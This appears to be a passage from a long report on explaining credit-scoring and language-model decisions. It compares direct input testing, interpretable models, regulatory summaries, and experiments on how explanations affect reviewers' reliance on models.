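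The best reply to Guo, Wu and Yiu is that a lender can design the system to make the reasons easier to check. It can give the language model a fixed list of fields, change the values of the fields named in a refusal, and see whether the decision changes. It could also use the language model only to extract facts from documents and leave the scoring to a formula that people can read. Guo, Wu and Yiu consider such hybrid designs among six counterarguments. The formula explains the scoring exactly, though the language model may still extract a fact wrongly.

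"Cannot" is therefore too strong, because the failure of three techniques in general does not show that every use of them breaks the rules. But a lender must show that its reasons are accurate, and an explanation that takes little compute and has good average fidelity is not enough to show that. Limits on using language models to refuse credit are reasonable until lenders have tested their own systems.

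### Language models in real lending systems

None of these tests measures how often an explanation names the wrong principal reasons when a language model refuses real applicants. Most use film reviews, exam questions or public datasets. Two recent tests are closer to real lending decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses 2,500 synthetic loan applications to look for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasons. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) uses real US mortgage applications in pairs that differ only in the neighbourhood's average income and minority share. Such pairs can reveal an influence that the stated reasons omit, but only if the auditor chose to vary that factor.

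A deployed system may also include documents that the lender retrieves for each case, or instructions that the lender revises every few weeks. If the provider updates the model, an explanation computed after a complaint may describe a different version from the one used to refuse the applicant. Each call costs more when the model reasons at length before answering. Liu and colleagues also expect small proxies to match large models less well on tasks that need complex reasoning.

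Some refusals may also be partly due to chance. If a model would refuse the same file in six runs out of ten, its attributions and stated reasons could look normal, and the applicant would not learn that the model might have approved her on another run. The lender can check for this by submitting her file several times.

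## Comparisons with direct testing and with interpretable models

A reviewer who suspects that a model relies on some input can change that input, run the file again and see whether the decision changes, instead of inferring this from an explanation. A lender can also avoid much of the need for such inference by choosing a model that people can read.

### Asking the model directly

Direct testing starts by turning a question into a claim that a count can support or refute. For example, "Does the model rely on postcode?" is too vague to test, but it can be restated as the claim that replacing an applicant's postcode with another applicant's would change fewer than one decision in 1,000.

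This approach easily distinguishes the loan model from the record-only model, even though the refused applicant's SHAP values are the same under both. Switching stable income on or off changes the decision for half of the applicants under the loan model and for none under the record-only model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* makes the more general point that once the task is defined, repeated queries can work better than attribution. Cickovic and Serafino also suggest structured "what if" changes to move beyond attribution.

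Suppose the reviewer draws 3,000 past applications at random, swaps the postcode in each for that of another random applicant, and finds that no decision changes. The true rate of change, $p$, could still be above zero, because the probability of seeing no changes in 3,000 files is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.1\%.$$

If the swap changes none of the 3,000 decisions, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it would change no more than about one decision in 1,000 (0.1%), because a higher true rate would produce no changes less than one time in 20. If none changed in 30,000 files, the bound would be 0.01%. If three of the 3,000 decisions had changed, the bound would be about 0.26%.

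The test takes 6,000 queries, two per file, which would cost $12 at the 0.2 cents a call used earlier for a large language model. A model whose answers vary between runs would need more calls per file. The result requires no assumption about how complicated the model is. It holds with a stated probability, and the definition of Günther and colleagues leaves out conclusions of that kind.

Direct testing relies on three assumptions. First, the files must be representative of the people the claim is about. A bound for all applicants may not apply to a small group of them. If 1% of applicants are recent immigrants, a sample of 3,000 files contains about 30 of theirs, and if none of those 30 decisions changes, the upper bound on the rate of change for that group is 9.5%. Second, the changed files must be realistic. Doubling a loan without changing the monthly repayment produces an application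 that nobody would submit, and the model's response to it may not matter. Third, the model must stay the same. If the vendor updates it a week after the test, the bound describes a model the lender no longer uses.

Even a well-run test can miss important effects. If 0.1% of decisions change, that could still mean 1,000 changed decisions among a million applicants. The score may also change when the decision doesn't, as happens with income in the record-only model, so a lender that uses scores to set interest rates should record both.

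The most serious weakness of testing a model by changing one input is that other inputs may carry the same information. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a US health survey to train models to identify people who had had a heart attack. One model's detection rate was 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. The researchers then set every term involving sex to zero. After that, changing the sex field could not change any result, but a gap of 4.3 points remained because the model's other inputs also differ between women and men. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute most of the original gap to these indirect effects, although by their own figures only about a third of it remained after the edit. To find such a gap, an auditor has to compare outcomes between groups,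 as bank examiners do with statistical tests.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also called it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity, especially when the data are tables of meaningful inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, repeats the recommendation with the qualification "if possible".

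The loan example supports her first argument. A tree with two questions reproduced every decision of the loan model, so a lender that had found the tree could use it instead of the model. An imperfect explanation may still be right about a particular applicant, but the argument shows that someone has to check whether it is.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested how closely post-hoc explanations match a model that people can read directly. Their model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a curve for each input and terms for some pairs of inputs, so a person can read each contribution from a graph. They compared the EBM's own ranking of its inputs with rankings from post-hoc methods, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical orders. Kernel SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME reached at most about 0.63, and its top ten included only about six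 of the EBM's top ten. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of importance, but people who can read the EBM don't need either estimate.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin's second argument depends on evidence that differs between datasets. The heart-attack study mainly measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. The EBM's AUC was 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best of the ten models and 0.841 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice among these models. Adding two inputs that often result from a heart attack (a diagnosis of angina or heart disease, and a chest scan) raised every model's AUC by about 0.05. This is one survey with self-reported diagnoses, but it shows that a complex model can be barely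 more accurate than a simple one, even with data from 442,067 respondents.

Broader benchmarks show a larger gap in predictive performance. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and tuned each type of model carefully. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines one of the benchmark's measures, improvability, as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. In one of the benchmark's comparisons, improvability was 14.4% for EBMs, 8.3% for LightGBM and 7.6% for CatBoost. The last two are black-box models built from many small trees. If the best method made 100 units of error on a dataset with these percentages, the EBM would make about 117 and CatBoost about 108.

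Tabular foundation models, which are large black-box networks trained in advance on many artificial or real tables, have since taken the lead on the benchmark. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's rankings from October 2026. The ratings implied that the leader, Kumo-Tabular, would beat tuned LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. On the 98 classification datasets of another benchmark, BeyondArena, improvability was 31.0% for tuned linear models, 20.6% for tuned CatBoost and 9.7% for Kumo-Tabular. Evidence that EBMs match boosted trees therefore no longer shows that they match the best available model.

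Averages also hide cases where a simple model fails badly. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight and is 1 for perfect predictions. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost, another model built from many trees, scored 0.815. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942. A decision tree scored 0.844 on the second dataset, which means that much of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost came from choosing the wrong simple model, although a tree that accurate may be too large to read.

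A lender cannot easily tell in advance which interpretable model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were consistently best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at classification, which includes predicting who will default, and a dataset's measurable characteristics did not reliably show which method would work.

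Interpretable models are harder to build for text and images. An additive score for an image would need a weight for every pixel, but the same pixel can show a tumour in one scan and healthy tissue in the next. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that researchers have built computer vision networks that are much more interpretable and no less accurate. However, such networks often make only the final step readable, for example by comparing parts of an image with stored examples. A person can see which example matched but not how the network recognised the match. For text, the hybrid of a language model and a readable scoring formula still doesn't explain how the language model extracts the facts.

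Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate is therefore often right for ordinary records but too strong as a general rule. A sensible policy would require a lender that wants to use a black box to train good interpretable models on its own data and show how much accuracy it would lose by using them. A gain of 0.001 in AUC hardly justifies giving up a model that reviewers can interpret. A large gain might, because a less accurate model also refuses more people who would have repaid.

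### How a readable model can mislead

A short formula can still give a false impression. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) include an example in *Unpacking the Black Box*, in a table about something else. They fitted a linear formula to predict default from eight inputs in credit records. Two of the inputs flagged whether the balance and the credit limit were missing for the applicant's most recent premium credit card. Both flags had a correlation of 0.26 with default, but their coefficients were +9.50 and −9.49.

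The missing-balance and missing-limit flags almost always have the same value, so their huge effects cancel out and leave a net coefficient of about +0.02. A reader who looked at each coefficient alone would wrongly conclude that a missing balance makes an applicant extremely risky and a missing limit makes her extremely safe. The formula may predict well, and a reader can check every calculation in it, but neither coefficient describes what happens to a real applicant. Merging the two flags would solve this problem, but with hundreds of correlated inputs, a lender would have to find and combine many such groups.

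Inputs can also be obscure. An applicant would learn very little from the weight of one input in the same data, "Bankcard balance magnitude algorithm over last 24 months". Another input flags that the number of months since her last debt collection is missing. This flag is associated with a lower risk of default, presumably because people who have never had a debt collected have no date to record, but she could mistake it for a fault in her file.

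A readable model makes some faults easier to find. A doctor who saw a previous angina diagnosis among the heart-attack model's most important features could object that a model relying on an existing diagnosis is hardly a screening test. But the model's curves do not show how many women's heart attacks it misses. The benefit of editing the EBM was that anyone could inspect the change, but it brought no special advantage in fairness. A full repair of the EBM, which included an adjustment for each sex, cut the detection gap to 1.0 points, while separate thresholds for women and men cut XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points.

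### Simple models or audited complex ones

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess compare two ways to regulate a lender when the regulator cannot fully understand a complex model. The lender wants to predict repayment accurately. The regulator also has other goals, such as similar treatment of different racial groups. She sees only a linear global proxy that summarizes the model using a few chosen inputs.

A regulator could allow only simple linear formulas, which she can read in full and dictate if she wishes. Or she could allow any model but require the coefficients in its summary to equal values she sets. The lender can comply with this second policy by adding a linear correction to its original score, and it keeps control of everything the summary leaves out.

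Let $f$ be the most accurate prediction, $f^P$ the regulator's ideal model, $x_S$ the inputs in the summary and $x_T$ the inputs allowed in a simple model. When the two sides want different predictions for the same population, the regulator does better with the audited complex model if and only if

$$\min_\beta \mathbb E\bigl[(f-f^P-x_S^\top\beta)^2\bigr] < \min_\beta \mathbb E\bigl[(f^P-x_T^\top\beta)^2\bigr].$$

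Simple models are better when the part of the disagreement that the summary cannot capture is larger than the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple formula cannot capture. This happens when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when a simple model loses little accuracy.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess also prove that the regulator does better when the summary uses inputs that capture her disagreement with the lender. If she is concerned about race, these are the inputs that best predict race, even if others matter more to the score. Explanation tools usually try instead to describe as much of the model's overall behaviour as possible.

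They tested this on about 300,000 US credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 variables to predict whether each person would default within 24 months. The simple models and the summaries used five. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The approval gap in the table is the approval rate for the majority minus the rate for minorities.

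| Policy | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, summary aimed at race | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted summary, the complex model was more accurate than the simple ones and had almost no approval gap. The general summary used inputs such as the share of accounts with late payments. The targeted one included the average credit limit and whether people paid off their cards, which better reflect differences in access to credit.

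In another test, the regulator wanted the model to predict well in a recession. The audited complex models again did better than the simple model she would have chosen, but targeting hardly helped. The error in the recession was 0.1555 with targeting and 0.1564 with the general summary. This test is weaker evidence because the researchers assumed who would default in a recession instead of observing who did.

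These results favour audits over very simple models, but not over all readable ones. A linear model that apparently used all 518 variables had an AUC of 0.860, close to the complex model's 0.867, so the five-variable limit caused much of the simple model's loss in accuracy. The study did not test an EBM, which might have kept most of the accuracy and let the regulator see much more. The theory also assumes that the lender cares only about accuracy. A lender that wanted to discriminate could match the five required coefficients and put the disparity into the rest of the model, so the regulator would still need to check approval rates.

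### Explanations as summary statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explanation is a statistic, like an average or a median. An average reduces a large dataset to one number, and SHAP reduces a complicated function, together with a population and a particular case, to a short list of numbers. Both leave out almost everything, so people can use them properly only if they know which question the numbers answer. Deciding what the regulator is worried about before choosing the summary applies the same principle.

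Counterfactuals and anchors do well by this standard because it is clear which questions they can and cannot answer. Feature attribution methods do worse because they disagree about which inputs are "important", so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

The properties in SHAP's uniqueness theorem concern how to divide a total fairly among inputs, which is a different idea from whether more income would help. This limits how far the theorem can be used to defend SHAP, even though Bordt and colleagues accept that such a derivation can in general connect a formula to an everyday idea.

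Bordt and colleagues apply the same test to interpretable models. An additive model shows directly how a prediction would change if an input changed, but it does not show whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once in use, because that also depends on who applies. They recommend using existing fairness measures for that purpose instead of trying to infer fairness from an explanation.

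A direct test requires a stated question, but it can follow an exploratory method that finds problems nobody suspected, as LIME did with the word "Posting". Statisticians similarly explore data without a fixed hypothesis and then test what they find.

The table matches common questions to the method that best answers each.

| Question | Best method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing this input alone change decisions? | Direct test on a random sample of real files | Permission to query the model, and realistic changes |
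| Do approval rates differ between groups? | Comparison of outcomes by group | Decisions, and known or estimated group membership |
| What would have got this applicant approved? | Counterfactual, checked by resubmitting the changed file | Queries; the full model to prove that no smaller change works |
| How does the model calculate a score? | Interpretable model, read directly | Meaningful inputs, with correlated ones grouped |
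| Why is this score above or below average? | SHAP | A stated comparison population and a stated way of filling in missing inputs |
| Which inputs counted most against this applicant? | SHAP values that raised her risk, grouped by topic | A check that changing the named inputs lowers the predicted risk |
| Has the model learned something nobody suspected? | LIME or SHAP on many cases, followed by a direct test | Inputs that people can recognise |
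| Does a complex model conflict with a particular aim of the regulator? | Summary built from inputs related to that aim | The model's scores on representative files, and a separate check of outcomes |
| What makes borrowers default? | Study of repayment designed to identify causes | Data on borrowers; an explanation of the lender's model can only suggest hypotheses |

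## Experiments on reviewers who are shown explanations

A correct explanation helps a reviewer only if it improves his decision. The lender's reviewer sees an application, the model's refusal and perhaps a list of SHAP values, and must uphold or overturn the refusal. Researchers have put many people in roughly his position, including doctors, bankers, recruiters and members of the public. They usually show explanations to a randomly chosen group and compare its decisions with those of people who see only the model's output.

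### What average accuracy hides

Reviewers over-rely on a model when they accept a wrong output, and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. Over-reliance is the more common error in experiments, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022).

Both rates can change a great deal while average accuracy stays the same. In a made-up example, reviewers see 100 files, each with a yes-or-no recommendation from a model that is correct on 80 of them.

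| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 76 | 76 |

The reviewers with explanations let through 16 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 8, but they also got eight more of the other files right, so a trial that measured only accuracy would find no effect. If the mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid, eight more applicants are denied a loan they should have had, and the correct decisions on other files don't help them.

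A reviewer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would be right 80% of the time, more often than either group. So when a model is more accurate than its reviewers, almost anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the model any better.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected earlier experiments in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and found that in every one the model would have done better alone. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

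A trial's design can also make over-reliance impossible. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers included only cases in which the model's advice was correct, so participants could go wrong only by rejecting it.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiment with 1,626 online workers and a model about as accurate as they were, so that blindly agreeing with it would not help. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation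 was usually LIME highlights on the words that most favoured the recommended answer.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when shown the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a pattern similar to the one in the constructed table.

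Book reviews were an exception. When the model misjudged one, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most participants could spot the model's mistakes on this task unaided, and so learned to trust it less.

The researchers also tried to design better explanations. One version highlighted the evidence for both answers, and another did so only when the model's confidence was low. With the second version, people agreed less often with low-confidence recommendations, but their final accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because someone who rejects bad advice still has to find the right answer. Participants were no more accurate with highlights that one of the researchers chose by hand, but they liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these highlights found the model's help useful, compared with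 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

Comparing explanations with confidence scores sets a demanding standard. A lender whose reviewers now see only "refuse" might gain more from adding explanations than this experiment suggests, but it should try adding the confidence score first because that is cheaper.

Technical training may not protect people from being misled by explanations. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work by Kaur and others in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. That finding was based on participants' own ratings of their trust, not on their decisions.

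### Clinicians and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published a larger test of experts in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions. They worked in 13 US states and each saw six AI predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary. Half of them also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray showing which areas the model had relied on.

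*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's account of the study for the University of Michigan, reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the maps highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density.

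To benefit from such a heat map, a clinician has to notice that the bright area is bone, infer that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and discard its advice. Each step is easy once somebody points it out. Similarly, in the study by Adebayo and colleagues on planted flaws, the only group that rejected the flawed dog-breed classifier had been warned about misleading cues.

Heat maps also added little in a test with 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with the model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could have come from seeing the scans a third time, since the heat map always came last. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, counts this test among the more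 reliable studies. It rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

### When people can see the model's formula

A misleading heat map can lead to bad decisions, and researchers can rule out this cause by showing people the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. The researchers varied only whether participants could see the formula and, in most of the experiments, whether it used two inputs or eight.

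In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the prediction more accurately, so they understood the model in that sense. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw an eight-input black box, even though copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate on ordinary apartments.

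The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. It therefore overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Another possible explanation is that people who predicted the model's price well had just written down a price that was too high, and stuck to it.

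This evidence is about interpretable models as much as explanations. A lender that follows Rudin's advice gets a model whose faults an expert can find, given time to study it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied their own formula this way to work out which apartments it would misprice. But they did not find that the formula helped people notice those faults while judging one case after another.

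Applicants may have the same difficulty. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, reports an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults imagined themselves as five different credit applicants and chose whether to accept or challenge each of the lender's decisions. Participants earned money for correct answers. The lender's model was a small decision tree. One group saw a list of all the data available to the model, with the average for past applicants. A second saw only the inputs that the model considered, with the importance of each and the direction of its effect. A third saw the two combined, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact rule that decided the case.

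The table leaves out the second group and gives the percentage of correct judgements for the others.

| Decision | Data list | Combination | Combination plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Correct refusal | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong refusal: false entry in the data | 92 | 95 | 93 |
| Wrong refusal: model relied on one input | 77 | 71 | 59 |
| Wrong refusal: model ignored relevant inputs | 51 | 36 | 31 |

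More detail about the model's logic slightly helped people notice false data but made them worse at noticing bad logic. In one case, the model refused someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of her available credit, solely because of debt collection accounts in the past two years. Adding the exact rule to the explanation cut the share of people who challenged the refusal from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it and did not ask whether it was a good rule.

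The participants didn't notice that they were doing worse. In the group with the data list, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. Confidence was 4 to 6 points higher in the other groups, although they all judged less accurately overall. Surveys that ask whether people like or understand an explanation are therefore weak evidence that it helps them. This limitation weakens another result from the review of medical imaging, in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactuals above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

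The experiment was limited because it had only one scenario for each type of error and no group without an explanation. The two refusals based on bad logic counted as wrong because the applicants were not predicted to miss a payment, but a participant could reasonably think that recent debt collections justified a refusal. The data list also had an advantage in the last row because it included inputs that the model had ignored. Everyone could see the applicant's profile, but an explanation limited to the inputs the model used does not draw attention to the others.

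### Bankers and recruiters who knew the model discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals with a model whose fault was plainly visible. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each chose twelve times between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had already done a short task, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done or how much money that applicant had returned.

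About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that did not. The advice came with a grade for each characteristic, based on LIME. The generic model's screen could show two pluses next to "Male" and two minuses next to "Female". The researchers had also told the participants who saw this model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

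Participants advised by the generic model followed its advice as often as the others followed the fair model's. The advice had a modest effect in both groups, and even when one applicant's overall grade was much better, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this was enough to change which applicants were chosen. Professionals favoured women when working without advice, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians.

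Most of these professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the models' advice, so by that measure they relied on it too little. A low acceptance rate doesn't show that reviewers are filtering out a model's faults, since these reviewers ignored much of the useful advice and still took on the bias.

Because no group saw the models' advice without explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations increased or reduced discrimination. It does show that disclosing the use of gender was not enough to stop discrimination. The incentives may have contributed, since the professionals were paid for results and the generic model was more accurate. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants discussed how they made such choices. They tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model.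 EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Reviewers' existing opinions also affect their decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research suggesting that people, including public officials, rely on a model's advice selectively, when it supports what they already believe. In their own experiment, the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as with none.

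### Making it cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking a model against the benefit of being right, which would explain the disappointing results and suggests that better ones are possible. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task, so people who didn't want to do the task wouldn't want to check the explanation either. For example, reading a written justification for the answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

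"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports studies in which 731 people tried to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. In easy mazes, people accepted its wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to follow. People also over-relied less when they were paid more for correct answers. In a final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

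These results show that explanations can sometimes reduce over-reliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can see whether a proposed way out runs into a wall. A reviewer cannot check a SHAP value of −20 for a missed payment in the same way, because nothing in the applicant's file shows whether −20 is right or whether the refusal was sensible.

Some parts of a credit decision are easier to check, as in the maze experiment. In the Financial Conduct Authority experiment, participants could compare the data the model had used with the applicant's profile, and more than nine in ten in every group caught the false entry. A counterfactual is also easy to check if the reviewer can change the input and resubmit the file with one click. Lenders that want explanations to reduce over-reliance should start with statements that reviewers can easily check.

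Another approach is to make reviewers think before they see the model's answer or its reasons. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before an explanation appears. These reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of right advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they heard about the model. Participants who could see the model's formula then corrected its large mistakes just as well as participants who could not. This suggests that making an estimate first removes the harm of seeing the formula, but this experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways too. For instance, participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction.

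The fourth experiment gives firmer evidence for a different remedy, because the researchers randomly assigned half of the 800 participants to see a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the model's price more than the others did, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. However, the warning pointed to exactly the combination that the model mishandled. A lender could flag unusual applications automatically, but the flags would not help with mistakes in applications that look ordinary.

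Both remedies take up reviewers' time. If a reviewer has to assess each application before seeing the score, the lender loses part of what it hoped to save by using a model. It could reserve this procedure for refusals near the cut-off, or for a random sample.

### How much an explanation could help

Before running an experiment, a lender can estimate how much explanations could improve reviewers' decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information for a decision and ask what it could add for an ideal reviewer, one who knows exactly how every pattern in the files relates to the outcome and always picks the best action.

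Let $x$ be everything in an applicant's file, $s$ the unknown truth (whether she would repay), $a$ the reviewer's action and $u(a,s)$ the value of that action if $s$ is true. The ideal reviewer's average result with the file, and without any information about the individual, is

$$R_X=\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb E\bigl[u(a,s)\mid x\bigr]\Bigr],\qquad R_\varnothing=\max_a \mathbb E\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr].$$

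Guo, Ustun and Hullman call the difference, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, the theoretic value of explanation. It doesn't depend on the explanation. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual programs compute their output from the file and the model, so they cannot add information about the applicant beyond what is in the file. An ideal reviewer would do equally well without them. If explanations help real reviewers, they do so by helping them use the information in the file.

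Suppose that 70% of a lender's applicants would repay and that every correct decision counts equally, so approving everyone is right 70% of the time. If a reviewer who used the applicants' files perfectly would be right 80% of the time, no explanation can raise a reviewer's accuracy above 80%. How much reviewers can improve depends on where they start. Those who start at 65%, which is worse than approving everyone, could in principle gain 15 points.

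The lender can then work out how much of this information its reviewers already use. It collects decisions they made without explanations and calculates the highest accuracy someone could reach using only those decisions and knowledge of how reliable they are. If that is 78%, the reviewers' judgements are missing only 2 points' worth of the useful information in the files. A reviewer may also have information that is not in the model's inputs, perhaps from a phone call with the applicant, in which case the limit is higher. The lender can detect this by checking whether adding the reviewers' decisions to the model's inputs improves predictions.

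Guo, Ustun and Hullman used this approach to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In the first, people had been poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they had much room to improve, and highlights from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points compared with showing them only the model's prediction. For the beer and book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected, and their effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this from a small pilot without explanations, before building the highlights.

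The approach also helps interpret the pooled evidence. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of them with explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman report its finding that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. That average combines tasks where explanations could improve decisions only a little with tasks where they could improve them a lot. It is a good reason not to assume that explanations help, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't help a particular lender's reviewers.

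The limit applies to one stated decision. An explanation may be more useful for deciding whether the model is fit for use than for deciding whether to approve an applicant. The word "Posting" didn't help classify any single newsgroup post, but it was decisive evidence against the classifier. Guo, Ustun and Hullman show that their method can also handle such questions, as long as there is a true answer to compare with the reviewer's. The ideal reviewer is still an awkward standard for people who can't know how every pattern in a file relates to repayment, and when files are complicated, the analyst has to simplify the data to estimate the limit.

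### Misread explanations and persuasive ones

A reviewer can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation that describes the model correctly. This happened in the apartment experiment, where participants saw the actual formula, and with the credit applicants who saw the exact rule. It probably happened with the clinicians too, since the heat maps highlighted the irrelevant features that the biased models used.

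An explanation can also persuade people when it has nothing to do with the model. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, one group saw words highlighted at random. Their accuracy rose by 7 points, compared with 10 points for real LIME highlights, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so the gain most likely came from making the model look more credible. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so trusting it improved their accuracy. With a worse model, the same highlights could have made them less accurate.

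For the logic questions in their experiment, Bansal and colleagues prepared a short supporting argument for every possible answer, partly from a textbook, because no program could produce sensible explanations. Participants saw the argument for whichever answer the model recommended. These arguments were not the model's reasons, and people who saw them did worse when the model was wrong. A large language model that justifies its own decision in fluent prose may have a similar effect.

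The two failures need different remedies. A clearer display, training or a warning about unusual files may help a reviewer who misreads a faithful explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, a clearer display will only make it more convincing, and the lender has to measure its fidelity before a reviewer sees it.

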